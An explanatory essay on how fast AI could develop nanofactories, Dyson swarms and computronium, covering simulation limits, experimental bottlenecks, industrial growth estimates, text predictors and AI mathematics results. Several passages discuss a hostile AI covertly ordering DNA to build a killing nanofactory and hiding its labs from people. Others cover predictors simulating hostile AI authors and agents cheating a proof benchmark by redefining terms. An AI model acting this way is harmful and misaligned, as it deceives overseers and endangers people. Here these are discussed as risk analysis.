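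Arguments about bottlenecks settle little without some idea of how large each bottleneck is. According to 80,000 Hours, informed people's estimates of how much AI could raise economic growth range from 0.3 percentage points a year to 1,000 per cent a year or more. Cotra says that people with low estimates expect obstacles that neat stories about the future leave out. People with high estimates reply that any given obstacle might lower a peak of 1,000 per cent but is no reason to expect growth to stay at 2 per cent.

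### Calculation in place of experiment

An AI that could simulate chemistry perfectly would need few experiments. Physicists have known the necessary equation, Schrödinger's, since 1926, but solving it exactly is out of reach for all but the smallest systems. The solution is a wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons at once. If a computer divides each direction of space into K points, one electron has K³ possible positions, and N electrons together have

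(K³)ᴺ = K³ᴺ

possible arrangements. With only ten points in each direction, every extra electron multiplies the storage by 1,000. A salt crystal's basic unit, with 28 electrons, would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A million times as much memory would make room for just two more electrons. Cleverer exact methods store less, but their cost still grows exponentially.

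Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, replaces the wavefunction with the density of electrons at each point in space, so the storage needed no longer grows exponentially with the number of electrons. But its equation includes a term for the electrons' effects on one another, and nobody knows that term's exact form. The simplest version treats the electrons around each point as if they were spread evenly. A more accurate method, called GW, models their interactions in more detail.

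titotal, the computational physicist who reviewed mechanosynthesis in 2023, gives typical running times on a computer with 128 processor cores. The soup method's cost grows as N³ and GW's as N⁴.

| Electrons | Soup method | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

titotal compares how well the methods predict the band gap, the range of energies that electrons in a solid cannot have, which determines the colour of an LED. The soup method is often wrong by a factor of two. Even the best GW calculations are off by 7 per cent for calcium oxide, 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. No existing method can guarantee an error below 1 per cent for every material.

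titotal applies this to a scenario of Yudkowsky's, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and someone unwittingly mixes the resulting proteins into a primitive nanofactory. That factory builds a better one, which builds a weapon that kills everybody at once. For each step, titotal asks whether an AI could calculate enough in advance to succeed within the first few tries, with almost no experiments. titotal puts the chance that at least one step fails this test above 99 per cent, while calling the verdicts on individual steps guesses.

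This is a strong argument against a plan with no experiments, but it barely applies to a plan that includes them. titotal accepts this and argues that the experiments would take time, produce mistakes and give people a chance to notice.

Calculation could also do more than the band gap suggests, because a designer doesn't have to predict every material and can choose reactions with a wide margin for error. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts in a reaction's energy barrier changes its predicted rate by a factor of about 50. That could ruin a design in which the wanted and unwanted reactions have similar barriers. But if the unwanted reaction has a barrier 0.5 electronvolts higher, it should run about 250 million times more slowly than the wanted one. Even if the calculation overstated that difference by 0.1 electronvolts, the unwanted reaction would still be about 5 million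 times slower.

Researchers don't know how many useful reactions have such margins. In CBN's carbon-placing tool, the two competing bonds are almost equally strong. On a crowded workpiece, the greater danger may be an unwanted reaction that nobody thought to calculate.

Faster computers would also help the approximate methods much more than the exact one. A machine a million times more powerful would finish the 19,000-year calculation in a week. Quantum computers might do better, since they could represent some quantum systems without listing every arrangement. titotal thinks this could work for certain chemistry problems, but quantum computers are immature.

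AI can sometimes avoid solving the equation, as AlphaFold did by learning from decades of experimental results. A model trained instead on approximate calculations would also learn the errors in them.

A calculation also can't supply facts that nobody has measured. As titotal points out, the exact band gap of a real lump of silicon depends on its impurities, temperature and pressure. This problem would be smaller for finished APM parts, whose structure is known by design, but the first tools would be much less orderly. Better simulation would therefore replace many, but not all, of the experiments needed to develop a nanofactory.

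### Waiting for experiments

Suppose that human researchers would need 50 years to develop a nanofactory, with 40 years spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for experiments. These figures are illustrative, as nobody has measured the real ones. AI that thought 1,000 times faster would do the 40 years of thinking in about 15 days, but the programme would still take 10 years because the experiments would run no faster.

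In general, a programme that takes people T₀ years would take

T = T₀ × [(1 − w)/s + w]

where w is the share of time spent waiting and s is how many times faster the AI thinks. However large s becomes, T can't fall below wT₀. Thinking 10,000 times faster, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, would save only another two weeks. To finish in two years, either the waiting would have to take up less than 4 per cent of the original 50 years, or the AI would have to reduce the waiting itself.

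Running experiments in parallel can greatly reduce the time they take. If a reaction works in all n trials, an experimenter can be 95 per cent sure only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in a million tries therefore takes about three million trials, however clever the experimenter is. At one trial a minute, a single microscope would need nearly six years, but 100 microscopes would need about three weeks.

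Parallel work helps much less when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Suppose half of the ten years' waiting is for a chain of such experiments and half is for independent trials. A hundred laboratories could finish the independent trials in 18 days, but the chain would still take five years. If the AI also chose its experiments well enough to skip four-fifths of the chain, the whole programme would take just over a year. Cotra's forecast is therefore compatible with substantial waiting, provided the AI has many laboratories and needs far fewer experiments than people do.

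An AI could also save time by running the follow-up experiments for every likely result before the earlier results are known. If three experiments follow one another and each has ten possible outcomes, there is one version of the first experiment, ten of the second and 100 of the third. Running all 111 at once would take no longer than running one. But six experiments in a row would require 111,111 versions, and the method doesn't work at all when a later experiment needs something that an earlier one has to make, such as a stiffer tool that must be built with a softer one.

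Laboratories could also get faster. An automated instrument can run for 168 hours a week, about four times a technician's 40. But someone would still have to build the hundred microscopes. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that progress in some fields might not speed up until industry does, because experiments need physical infrastructure.

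### Robots that build robots

An industrial explosion is growth that accelerates because robots and factories make more robots and factories. Forethought divides it into three stages. In the first, AI monitors human workers through cameras and microphones and tells them what to do next. Forethought estimates that this could increase physical output about tenfold. Better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again.

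In the middle stage, robots replace the human workers. Forethought imagines a $100,000 humanoid robot that does the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year, because it works day and night and is twice as productive. It would repay its cost in five months. The estimated time for the robots to multiply is longer, about a year, mainly because they would also have to build the factories. Elsewhere, however, Forethought's note gives "a few years".

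Production usually gets cheaper as it expands. Based on other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. It also estimates that there is enough sunlight for about 10¹⁴ robots, a billion times the number of humanoid robots built by 2025. Growing from the 2025 number to that limit takes 30 doublings. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, all 30 take about six years, compared with 30 years at a constant growth rate.

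The final stage is nanotechnology, with doubling times of days or weeks. The evidence for this comes mostly from biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. The Forethought note also extrapolates the fall in costs, and its most aggressive calculation gives a doubling time of less than a second. No factory could double that fast, so the extrapolation must stop applying at some point, but nobody knows where.

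The estimate for ordinary industry in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) has a firmer basis, because it uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. Binder replaces the workers in the tables with robots and computer chips, then calculates the fastest possible growth if industry reinvests everything it produces. Output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

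The calculation assumes no new technology, and even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely change the result. The share of output that is reinvested matters far more. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and an automated economy that reinvested only half would double every 20 months. Growth would start slowly, because today's economy has few robots and too few machine tools to make many more. Binder expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years and the second to take another two.

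A few tasks might be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, moving everyone into that task would let production grow 20-fold before workers ran short. If production doubled every year, that growth would take a little over four years, during which AI might learn to do the remaining tasks. This assumes that people could learn those tasks and would move to where the work was.

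### Solar power that doubles in weeks

Binder's much faster figure, which Epoch AI singles out, is based only on energy. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, he asks how quickly a solar power system could produce the energy needed to build another like it. If this takes T days, the system can't grow faster than 1/T per day, so its doubling time is at least 0.69T days.

Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to last 25 years. Binder designs panels that last one year. Each is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick that robots would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so strongly that half a thousandth of a millimetre is enough. A square metre weighs 100 grams and delivers 40 watts on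 average. The system also includes power converters, aluminium transmission lines up to 1,000 km long and batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron.

This system repays its energy in 10.4 days. Its factories take energy to build too, and the faster the economy grows, the less each factory has produced before industry needs the next one. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, the growth rate r per day has to satisfy

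10.4r + 154r² = 1

where the second term represents the factories. The solution is r = 0.054, a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials and build the factories raises this to 16 days.

Some of the design's assumptions are optimistic. It needs abundant robot labour and a kind of perovskite cell that nobody yet makes at scale. The battery's catalyst would have to last a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. Binder used Claude Opus, an Anthropic language model, to help design the system and estimate how light its factories could be. Most of the factories repay their energy between one and six times as fast as comparable industries do today, but the trucks repay theirs 19 times as fast. World reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at about 100 terawatts, five or six times humanity's present power use, although seawater contains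 more iodine and other designs may not need caesium.

A more important limitation is that an economy needs more than energy. Binder's tables show that even free energy would cut the economy's minimum doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because industries such as steel and machine tools would then limit growth. To double everything in weeks, engineers would have to redesign those industries as drastically as Binder redesigned solar power. He thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which need long supply chains.

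| Source | What doubles | Doubling time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Robots, at first | About a year | Today's hardware under AI control |
| Binder | Physical output | About a year | 2017 methods with full automation |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* | Solar power system | At least 16 days | One-year panels and abundant robots |
| Forethought | Robots, eventually | Days or weeks | Machines can match small animals |

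Binder also discussed his work on a podcast, Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. The person who reposted the episode on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give little evidence of how likely it is. That criticism is fair, because a maximum growth rate assumes that every industry expands in step and that nobody uses the output for anything except further growth. Given full automation, doubling every year or two seems credible, but doubling every few weeks remains speculative.

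Nanotechnology would still be limited by energy. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* points out that its batteries and power lines would obey the same physics, so an economy that stored power overnight and moved it over long distances would still take weeks to double. If it did everything locally, energy limits might allow it to double in several days. Even Binder's thin panels take 28 hours to generate the energy used to make them, and longer if they also power anything else. The energy supply from solar panels would therefore soon limit the growth of a nanofactory that could copy itself in Drexler's three hours.

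### Permission and resistance

If a solar power system that matched humanity's present power supply doubled every 16 days, it would cover all the world's land after about eight doublings, or in less than five months. The people living there would object long before then, so the builders would have to stop expanding this fast, move into space or overcome the resistance.

Governments can act quickly when AI alarms them. According to Binder, the US government placed temporary export controls on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, days after its release. Governments would have obvious reasons to restrict APM, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists alongside bioweapons and drone swarms as a destructive technology that AI could bring.

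Binder thinks regulation would slow an industrial explosion but not stop it. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in another, and if the United States gave them up, China could gain a vastly larger industrial base. In a summary of Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, he still estimates a doubling roughly every year under heavy regulation.

Competition makes a permanent worldwide ban hard to sustain, but even a temporary one could make a forecast badly wrong. Binder calls a few years' delay in adopting AI a rounding error compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, but three years of licensing disputes would more than double the wait of a year or two that Cotra forecasts. Restraint can also last for decades, as it has with nuclear weapons, which many countries could have built but only a few have.

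An AI acting against people's wishes would face different delays. It wouldn't apply for permits, but it would have to hide its laboratories, purchases and failed experiments. titotal argues that each experiment gives people another chance to discover the plan, and that other AI systems could help them watch for it. Secrecy would therefore make it harder to run a great many experiments at once, which is the best way to save time.

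### Discovery and construction

Fast thinking would help with computronium mainly at the design stage. Chip designers already simulate circuits well, so AI could try out huge numbers of reversible designs before anyone made one. It would then have to wait for a factory to make test chips. If each chip took three months, 20 successive revisions would take five years. New materials such as superconductors would require more experiments, and mass production would require more chip factories, which Binder expects to be hard to multiply.

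A Dyson swarm needs less discovery but far more construction. Covering all the Earth's land with Binder's panels would supply only about a sixty-billionth of the Sun's output. AI could speed up Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury plan most by shortening the five years they allow for turning rock into working collectors. If that step took one month, their growth equation would give a doubling time of about 12 days and a complete swarm in under two years. Mercury's heat would then limit the speed of construction, even for a swarm of thin film. A complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit would leave the Earth in the dark, so people there would want a guarantee of sunlight. Leaving a gap for the Earth would reduce the swarm's power by less than a billionth, but the swarm's owners would have to keep the gap open forever.

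For APM, unlike a Dyson swarm, most of the difficulty is in discovery. CBN's experiments are an early step towards a first nanofactory, and many of the later steps would have to happen in sequence, because each generation of tools would have to build the next. A hundred generations would take about two years at one a week, or more than eight years at one a month. Nobody has a good estimate of the number of generations or how long each would take, so Cotra's year or two is possible but has little evidence behind it.

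## What a system trained only to predict text could produce

Cotra's forecast starts from AI that already outperforms the best human experts, and critics doubt that predicting text could ever produce such AI. A pure predictor takes in text and continues it. It is trained without reinforcement learning and has no tools and no software that lets it act on its own.

In a trivial sense, a system trained only to predict text could write a working design for a nanofactory, a Dyson swarm or computronium, because it gives every possible document some probability. This matters only if people could get a working design out of it in a reasonable number of tries and recognise it when they saw it.

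### How prediction is scored

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is the average negative log probability:

loss = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ)/n

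Here n is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token, given all the earlier ones.

Suppose the text is "Carbon forms diamond" and each word is one token. A model might give "Carbon" a probability of 1/1,024 as the first word, "forms" 1/32 after "Carbon", and "diamond" 1/8 after "Carbon forms". The negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are 10, 5 and 3, and the loss is their average, 6 bits per word. If the model had given "diamond" a probability of 1/2, the loss would have been about 5.3 bits per word.

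No model can reduce the loss on ordinary text to zero, because the third word could just as well have been "graphite" or "bonds". The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word follows the preceding text. The formula doesn't measure truth, so if half the writers who begin a certain sentence finish it with a common mistake, the best predictor gives that mistake a probability of one half.

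To write, the program picks a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

### The human ceiling

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and none of them knew how to make a nanofactory. The best prediction of human text is human-level text, so even a perfect predictor should write about as well as the people it learned from and make the same kinds of mistakes.

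Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this argument in *Transcendence*. They imagine several experts who answer the same questions, and a model that learns from an unlimited number of their answers. The model's probabilities become the average of the experts' probabilities. If three experts are right 60, 70 and 80 per cent of the time, the model is right 70 per cent of the time, so it does worse than the best expert. The proof assumes that each expert is equally likely to answer any question, and that the model samples directly from its probabilities.

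In the best-known reply, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, because the writer may have used information that isn't on the page yet. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its family of language models.)

One of his examples is a list that gives a number and then its two prime factors. Suppose one row gives 460,763, then 523 and 881, with the smaller prime first. Whoever made the list started with the primes and multiplied them, which takes a minute on paper. The predictor is given 460,763 and must predict 523. The simplest method is to divide by each prime in turn, and 523 is the 99th. A model that had learned only to expect a three-digit prime would have 143 candidates, so its loss would be about 7 bits, compared with zero for a model that could factor the number.

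Suppose a row in a list gives the product of two 300-digit primes, followed by the primes themselves. To predict the primes, a model would need mathematics that no human has, because nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to recover them from the product. If the row gave the primes first, the model would only have to multiply them, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

Researchers writing a scientific paper know the result of their experiment because they ran it. A model predicting the text has to work out the result from the description that comes before it. In CBN's experiments, the calculated bond strengths slightly favoured the carbon staying on the tool, but it nearly always moved to the chip. A model that predicted this before reading the results would have needed a better grasp of the chemistry than those calculations gave.

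Yudkowsky similarly argues that an actress who plays a real person may have to guess which mistakes that person would make, but that this doesn't make her equally prone to them.

His reply refutes the claim that prediction must stop at human level, because a model can keep reducing its loss long after it has matched the people who wrote its training text. It doesn't show that any particular model will exceed human level, and he admits that GPT obviously won't factor large numbers. Some readers objected to his statement that the training task is harder than being a human, because being human isn't a task with a fixed top score. One reviewer thought he had retreated in the comments to a weaker claim, that human ability isn't enough to do the prediction task perfectly. That weaker claim is true, and it is enough to show that the task doesn't impose a ceiling at human level.

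### Models that beat their teachers

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues showed that a small predictor could play chess better than anyone whose games it had learned from. They trained models to predict the next character in written records of games from Lichess, a free chess website. They never gave the models the rules or a view of the board. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. Both played at a rating of about 1500.

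They did so only at a low temperature, a setting that makes the program favour the most likely options and, near zero, almost always pick the single most likely one. Suppose 40 per cent of weak players find the best move in some position, while the other 60 per cent divide evenly among six different blunders. A program that samples from these probabilities plays the best move 40 per cent of the time, while one that always picks the most likely move plays it every time. Lowering the temperature is like taking a vote among the players, in which the best move wins because each blunder gets fewer votes.

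Voting fails when people make the same mistake. If 60 per cent of the players had chosen the same blunder, the program would have chosen it every time. The method also needs variety in the data. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues extended this work to factual knowledge in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025). They invented a world of fictional people and places and had simulated experts write paragraphs about it that contained deliberate errors. They trained GPT-2, a small, old OpenAI model, on the paragraphs. With 100 experts, each right about only 20 per cent of the facts, the model could correctly answer more than 80 per cent of the questions about this world. The experts' errors were independent, so the right answer was usually more common than any one wrong answer.

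Even though real experts often share misconceptions, a model can do better than any of them if people write mostly about what they know. Lawyers, for example, write more about law than chemists do, so their answers dominate the data on legal questions. This violates the earlier proof's assumption that every expert is equally likely to answer.

Designing a nanofactory would depend more on the ability to combine facts when no one person knows them all. A chemist may have published a reaction that suits a certain tool, and an engineer the stiffness of an arm that could hold the tool, without either having read the other's work. Abreu and colleagues test this ability with questions that join two facts known to different experts. They argue that a model can learn to answer such questions if it favours simple solutions and if a general rule for joining facts is simpler than memorising every combination.

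These results rule out a strict human ceiling. They are still a long way from a nanofactory, because in each case the necessary knowledge was already in the data, spread among many people. Chess players had already found the good moves, though they didn't play them reliably, but a vote among chemists can't reveal how a reaction behaves if none of them has tried it.

### What training finds

A perfect predictor would draw every conclusion that its training text supports. If nobody had measured the speed of some reaction, and two speeds were consistent with everything ever written, it would have to allow for both unless it could calculate the speed from physics. With unlimited computing it could, because the relevant physical laws are known. A real model has limited training text and limited computing for each token.

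The limit on computing matters for molecular design. Titotal estimates that one of the better approximate methods would take two years on 128 processor cores to handle 1,000 electrons. If each core performs ten billion operations a second, that is about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, uses about two operations per parameter for each token. It would use about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations to write a paper of 10,000 tokens, about 4,000 times too few for the calculation, even if the model did nothing else. The model might find a shortcut, as AlphaFold did for proteins, but it would need experimental results to learn from.

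Training also puts little weight on the facts that engineers most need. In one of CBN's tests, 184 of 197 attempts succeeded. A model that gave equal probability to every number from 0 to 197 would have a loss of less than 8 bits on the number of successes. At 6 bits a word, the loss on a 5,000-word paper is 30,000 bits, so predicting this main result with certainty would reduce the loss by less than 0.03 per cent. Early in training, learning grammar and style can reduce it much more.

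Large models should learn a good deal of chemistry, because less of the remaining loss comes from grammar as models improve, and chemistry that helps to predict one paper also helps with thousands of others. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that a predictor is likely to represent a writer's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant parts of the world, because extra detail about distant things improves the predictions less and less. The inside of an untested molecular machine is very distant from most writers, which suggests that a predictor would represent it in little detail.

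### Asking for a paper from 2045

A model may be able to do more than its ordinary answers suggest. In an influential account that the blog Astral Codex Ten summarises, the pseudonymous writer janus describes language models as simulators. A language model determines how a text develops from its opening, just as the laws of physics determine how a situation develops from its starting state. A chemist in that text is a character the model produces, and the model itself isn't trying to solve the chemist's problem.

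The simulator view explains why a prompt's wording can matter so much. janus describes a user who asked a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a clever one. On this view, a stupid answer was a likely continuation of the first prompt but not of the second.

A user could prompt the model with the start of a text in which someone has already solved the problem, such as the title and abstract of a paper dated 2045 that describes a working nanofactory, and let the model write the rest.

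The most likely continuation is a plausible paper, which may not be correct. All the model's training text dates from before 2045, so the documents that most resemble the prompt are science fiction and forecasts. Even a model that treated the paper as real would have to fill in details that nobody knows. If the design depends on 50 yes-or-no choices that existing text leaves open, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, equally plausible papers. If only one describes a working machine, a million attempts would almost certainly miss it, and readers could not pick it out by its style.

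A more capable model could settle some of the choices by reasoning. If it settled 30 of the 50, about a million plausible papers would remain.

Small models show that fluent text is weak evidence of understanding. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained on classical Chinese that explained Bitcoin, in flawless grammar, in terms of the ritual jade of the Zhou dynasty. The paper also describes a version of GPT-2 that wrote about scientists failing to uncover the secrets of the "warp drive". Larger models make far fewer errors of this kind, but the ones they make can be much harder to spot.

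Hubinger and colleagues, who studied this way of using predictors in detail, compare the training text to the view from a camera. A prompt can specify only what the camera shows. Someone can therefore ask a predictor to continue a document that claims a nanofactory works, but can't make it a condition that the nanofactory really works.

Hubinger and colleagues tried a similar prompt on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. The prompt was titled as a full solution to the AI alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The model generated text stating that there was unfortunately no single solution. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model generated an announcement of a full solution and a description of what the report would cover. They note that they could not tell whether this was the best the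 model could do.

They also suspect that such models treat a future date as a sign of fiction. GPT-3.5 often judged news articles inauthentic when they carried dates after 2022, but it was inconsistent and could reject an article dated 2050 yet accept the same article dated 2100. Developers could train a model on text in date order, so that it always predicted later writing from earlier writing, or label every document with its date and source. A user could also add supporting evidence to the prompt, such as news coverage and signed endorsements from experts. These methods might produce a forecast instead of a story, but they would not add to the model's knowledge of chemistry.

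A convincing prompt can also be dangerous, because the predictor might treat an AI as the likely author of the nanofactory paper. Similarly, a brilliant chess game most likely came from a grandmaster in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. If the predictor predicted what a hostile AI would write, it could produce a design meant to harm whoever built it. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this could happen even if the predictor were far from superintelligent. They prefer to prompt for the work of human researchers in a world without advanced AI. With such precautions, they considered prediction the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work from a language model.

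### Models that know only the past

Researchers can test how far a model can predict beyond its data by training it on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text published before 1931. Its loss on short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events rises for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. The models in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) show a similar rise around their cutoff dates.

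A paper from 2045 is as far beyond the training data of a model with text up to 2026 as 1949 was beyond talkie's. The comparison is rough because talkie is much smaller than the leading models, and some of the rise may come from new names and words. But some later text leaked into talkie's training data, so it has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, and it would presumably have done worse without that text.

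Levine and colleagues also tested whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program from a few examples. It solved a few problems, all with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In its best result, it was shown a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Nobody had written such a program by 1930, so this is real generalisation, though a very small step.

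Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Levine and colleagues suggest also testing models on inventions, such as the process behind the photocopier, patented in 1942. The photocopier test is a better guide to whether such a model could invent a nanofactory, because an inventor also has to find materials that behave as the design requires, while Einstein could draw mainly on facts already in print.

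Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, doubts that better answers lead to breakthroughs like Einstein's. He wants AI that challenges what it learned from its training data and asks questions nobody else has asked. Training on prediction rewards a model for anticipating surprising results, as long as they appear in the training text. But the low temperature that improved the chess models makes surprising answers less likely, because it favours whatever most people would say. If most chemists wrongly dismissed a reaction, a program that always chose the most likely answer would give the same wrong answer.

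### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. One of his reasons is that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, and the model can never get back, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

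(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is right 90 per cent of the time, but a design of 10,000 tokens is right only about once in 22,000 tries.

LeCun's deeper reason is that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at two million bytes a second, has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. That is comparable to all the text that a large language model learns from. The child has learned how objects fall, bend and block each other, and can plan by imagining what an action would do. LeCun thinks AI should learn similarly, by building a model of the world from video and other sensory data and using it to plan.

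The argument about errors is the weaker of the two, because it assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake. People often correct themselves in writing, so a predictor can learn to write out its working, find a contradiction and go back to fix it.

The best reply to the argument about the physical world is that intelligence doesn't require a large quantity of sensory data. Children born blind receive far less of it and still grow up to reason as well as anyone else. Everyday experience is also a poor guide to molecules, which stick together, jiggle constantly and are barely affected by gravity. Chemists learn about molecules through instruments and record most of what they learn as text, numbers and images.

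Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* gives a more general reply to people who dismiss AI as mere next-token prediction. It argues that at the level where this description fits an AI, people are also predictors, since they predict what their senses will register next. Knowing what a system learned to do doesn't tell us how it does it. This answers the dismissal, but not LeCun's complaint that text is the wrong thing to predict.

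LeCun has a strong point about practical skill. Much of what a group like Moriarty's learns about preparing surfaces and restoring tips never appears in a paper, and a text predictor can't learn what nobody has recorded. But his conclusion is about human-level intelligence in general, and a program could fall well short of that and still design a useful molecule. The most capable current systems are also trained with reinforcement learning, so their successes don't show whether prediction alone would have been enough.

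### From a document to a machine

A pure predictor could probably contribute to all three technologies, but it would have more to work from for some than for others. Textbooks cover the orbital mechanics of a Dyson swarm, and the properties of thin metal film are published, so a good predictor might well produce a sound design for a single collector. It would have to guess how to turn Mercury's rock into billions of collectors without people. For computronium, engineers already describe circuits in code and check them by simulation, so a predictor could plausibly write a small reversible circuit that works, but the best material is unknown. The predictor would have the least to work from for a nanofactory, since CBN has evidence for only four kinds of reaction.

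Even if the predictor produced a correct design, it couldn't order a part, clean a silicon surface or detect that a tool had lost its carbon. People or other machines would have to do that work and put the results into the next prompt.

Engineers could also settle questions that the predictor can't. If 20 yes-or-no choices were still open, testing each one separately would take 20 experiments, while testing whole designs might require building up to about a million of them. Separate tests are possible only if engineers can tell whether each part works without the others. They can do that for a molecular tool by using a microscope. A factory that has to make its own replacement tools is much harder to test in pieces, because a fault in one machine can spoil the tools that all the others depend on.

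## What systems built on language models have achieved in science

The AI systems that now produce scientific results began as text predictors, but their developers have added reinforcement learning, long reasoning, tools and software that lets a model act over many steps. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship model, credits both pre-training (the text-prediction stage) and reinforcement learning. Astra therefore shows what a text predictor can become after further training.

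### What developers add to a text predictor

Reinforcement learning works best on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If p(y) is the probability that the model produces the attempt y, and R(y) is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, training tries to increase

J = Σ p(y)R(y)

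The sum covers every possible attempt, so J is the model's chance of success.

Reinforcement learning can remove mistakes that a model trained only to predict text would copy. Even if 60 per cent of a model's attempts at a problem repeat the same mistake and only 5 per cent are right, reinforcement learning could make it right nearly every time, because the reward doesn't depend on how common an answer is.

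However, training can only strengthen successes that occur. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a run of 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of including a success. If it solves the problem once in a billion attempts, that chance is one in a million. Developers can make success on hard problems less rare by starting with easier ones. A lack of marks is harder to overcome. A program can mark a sum, a proof or a piece of software, but nobody can write one that determines whether an untried reaction works.

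In long reasoning, a model writes out its working before it answers. This gives it a chance to detect its own mistakes and lets it do more computation. A trillion-parameter model would need about 40 million tokens of working to perform as many operations as one of the better simulations of 1,000 electrons.

Giving the model tools is a better solution, because a model that can run programs can start the simulation and read the result. The simulation's own errors remain, and the model still can't obtain facts that nobody has measured unless one of its tools is a laboratory instrument.

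An agent is a model running in a loop for hours or days, with software carrying out each action the model chooses and returning the result. An agent can test its work as it goes, which weakens LeCun's argument that small errors must accumulate, but the agent still has to judge which approach to spend the next ten hours on.

### Mathematics, where software can mark the work

Mathematics is the science furthest from the physical world, and it has the most reliable way of checking results. A mathematician can write a proof in the programming language Lean, and software then checks every step and rejects any that doesn't follow.

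FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98 per cent, and Epoch AI reports 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems. According to the technology outlet QbitAI, the best score was about 5 per cent when the tier opened in July 2025 with an earlier set of 50 problems. The answer to each problem was already known, so a high score shows skill but doesn't establish that a model can discover anything.

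*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used 68 conjectures that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied and that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. An AI agent had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean without human help, within 72 hours and for at most $300. The agent had no internet access, but it could search 476,000 mathematics papers, run mathematical software and delegate work to other agents.

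A pre-release version of Astra settled 2 of the 68 problems. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, settled none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that the expected cost of a solution, including failed attempts, is about $10,000, which is modest for a problem of this quality.

The fixed list matters because AI companies usually announce their successes and say little about their failures. A model could also cheat by redefining a term to make the conjecture trivially true, so the researchers' software compared every definition with a trusted copy and rechecked the whole proof where the agent could not access it.

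Further attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, brought Astra's total to five conjectures. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. One of the five was probably the oldest open Erdős problem, dating from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two groups of members have the same total, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest member is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that in a set of n numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ if the set is large enough.

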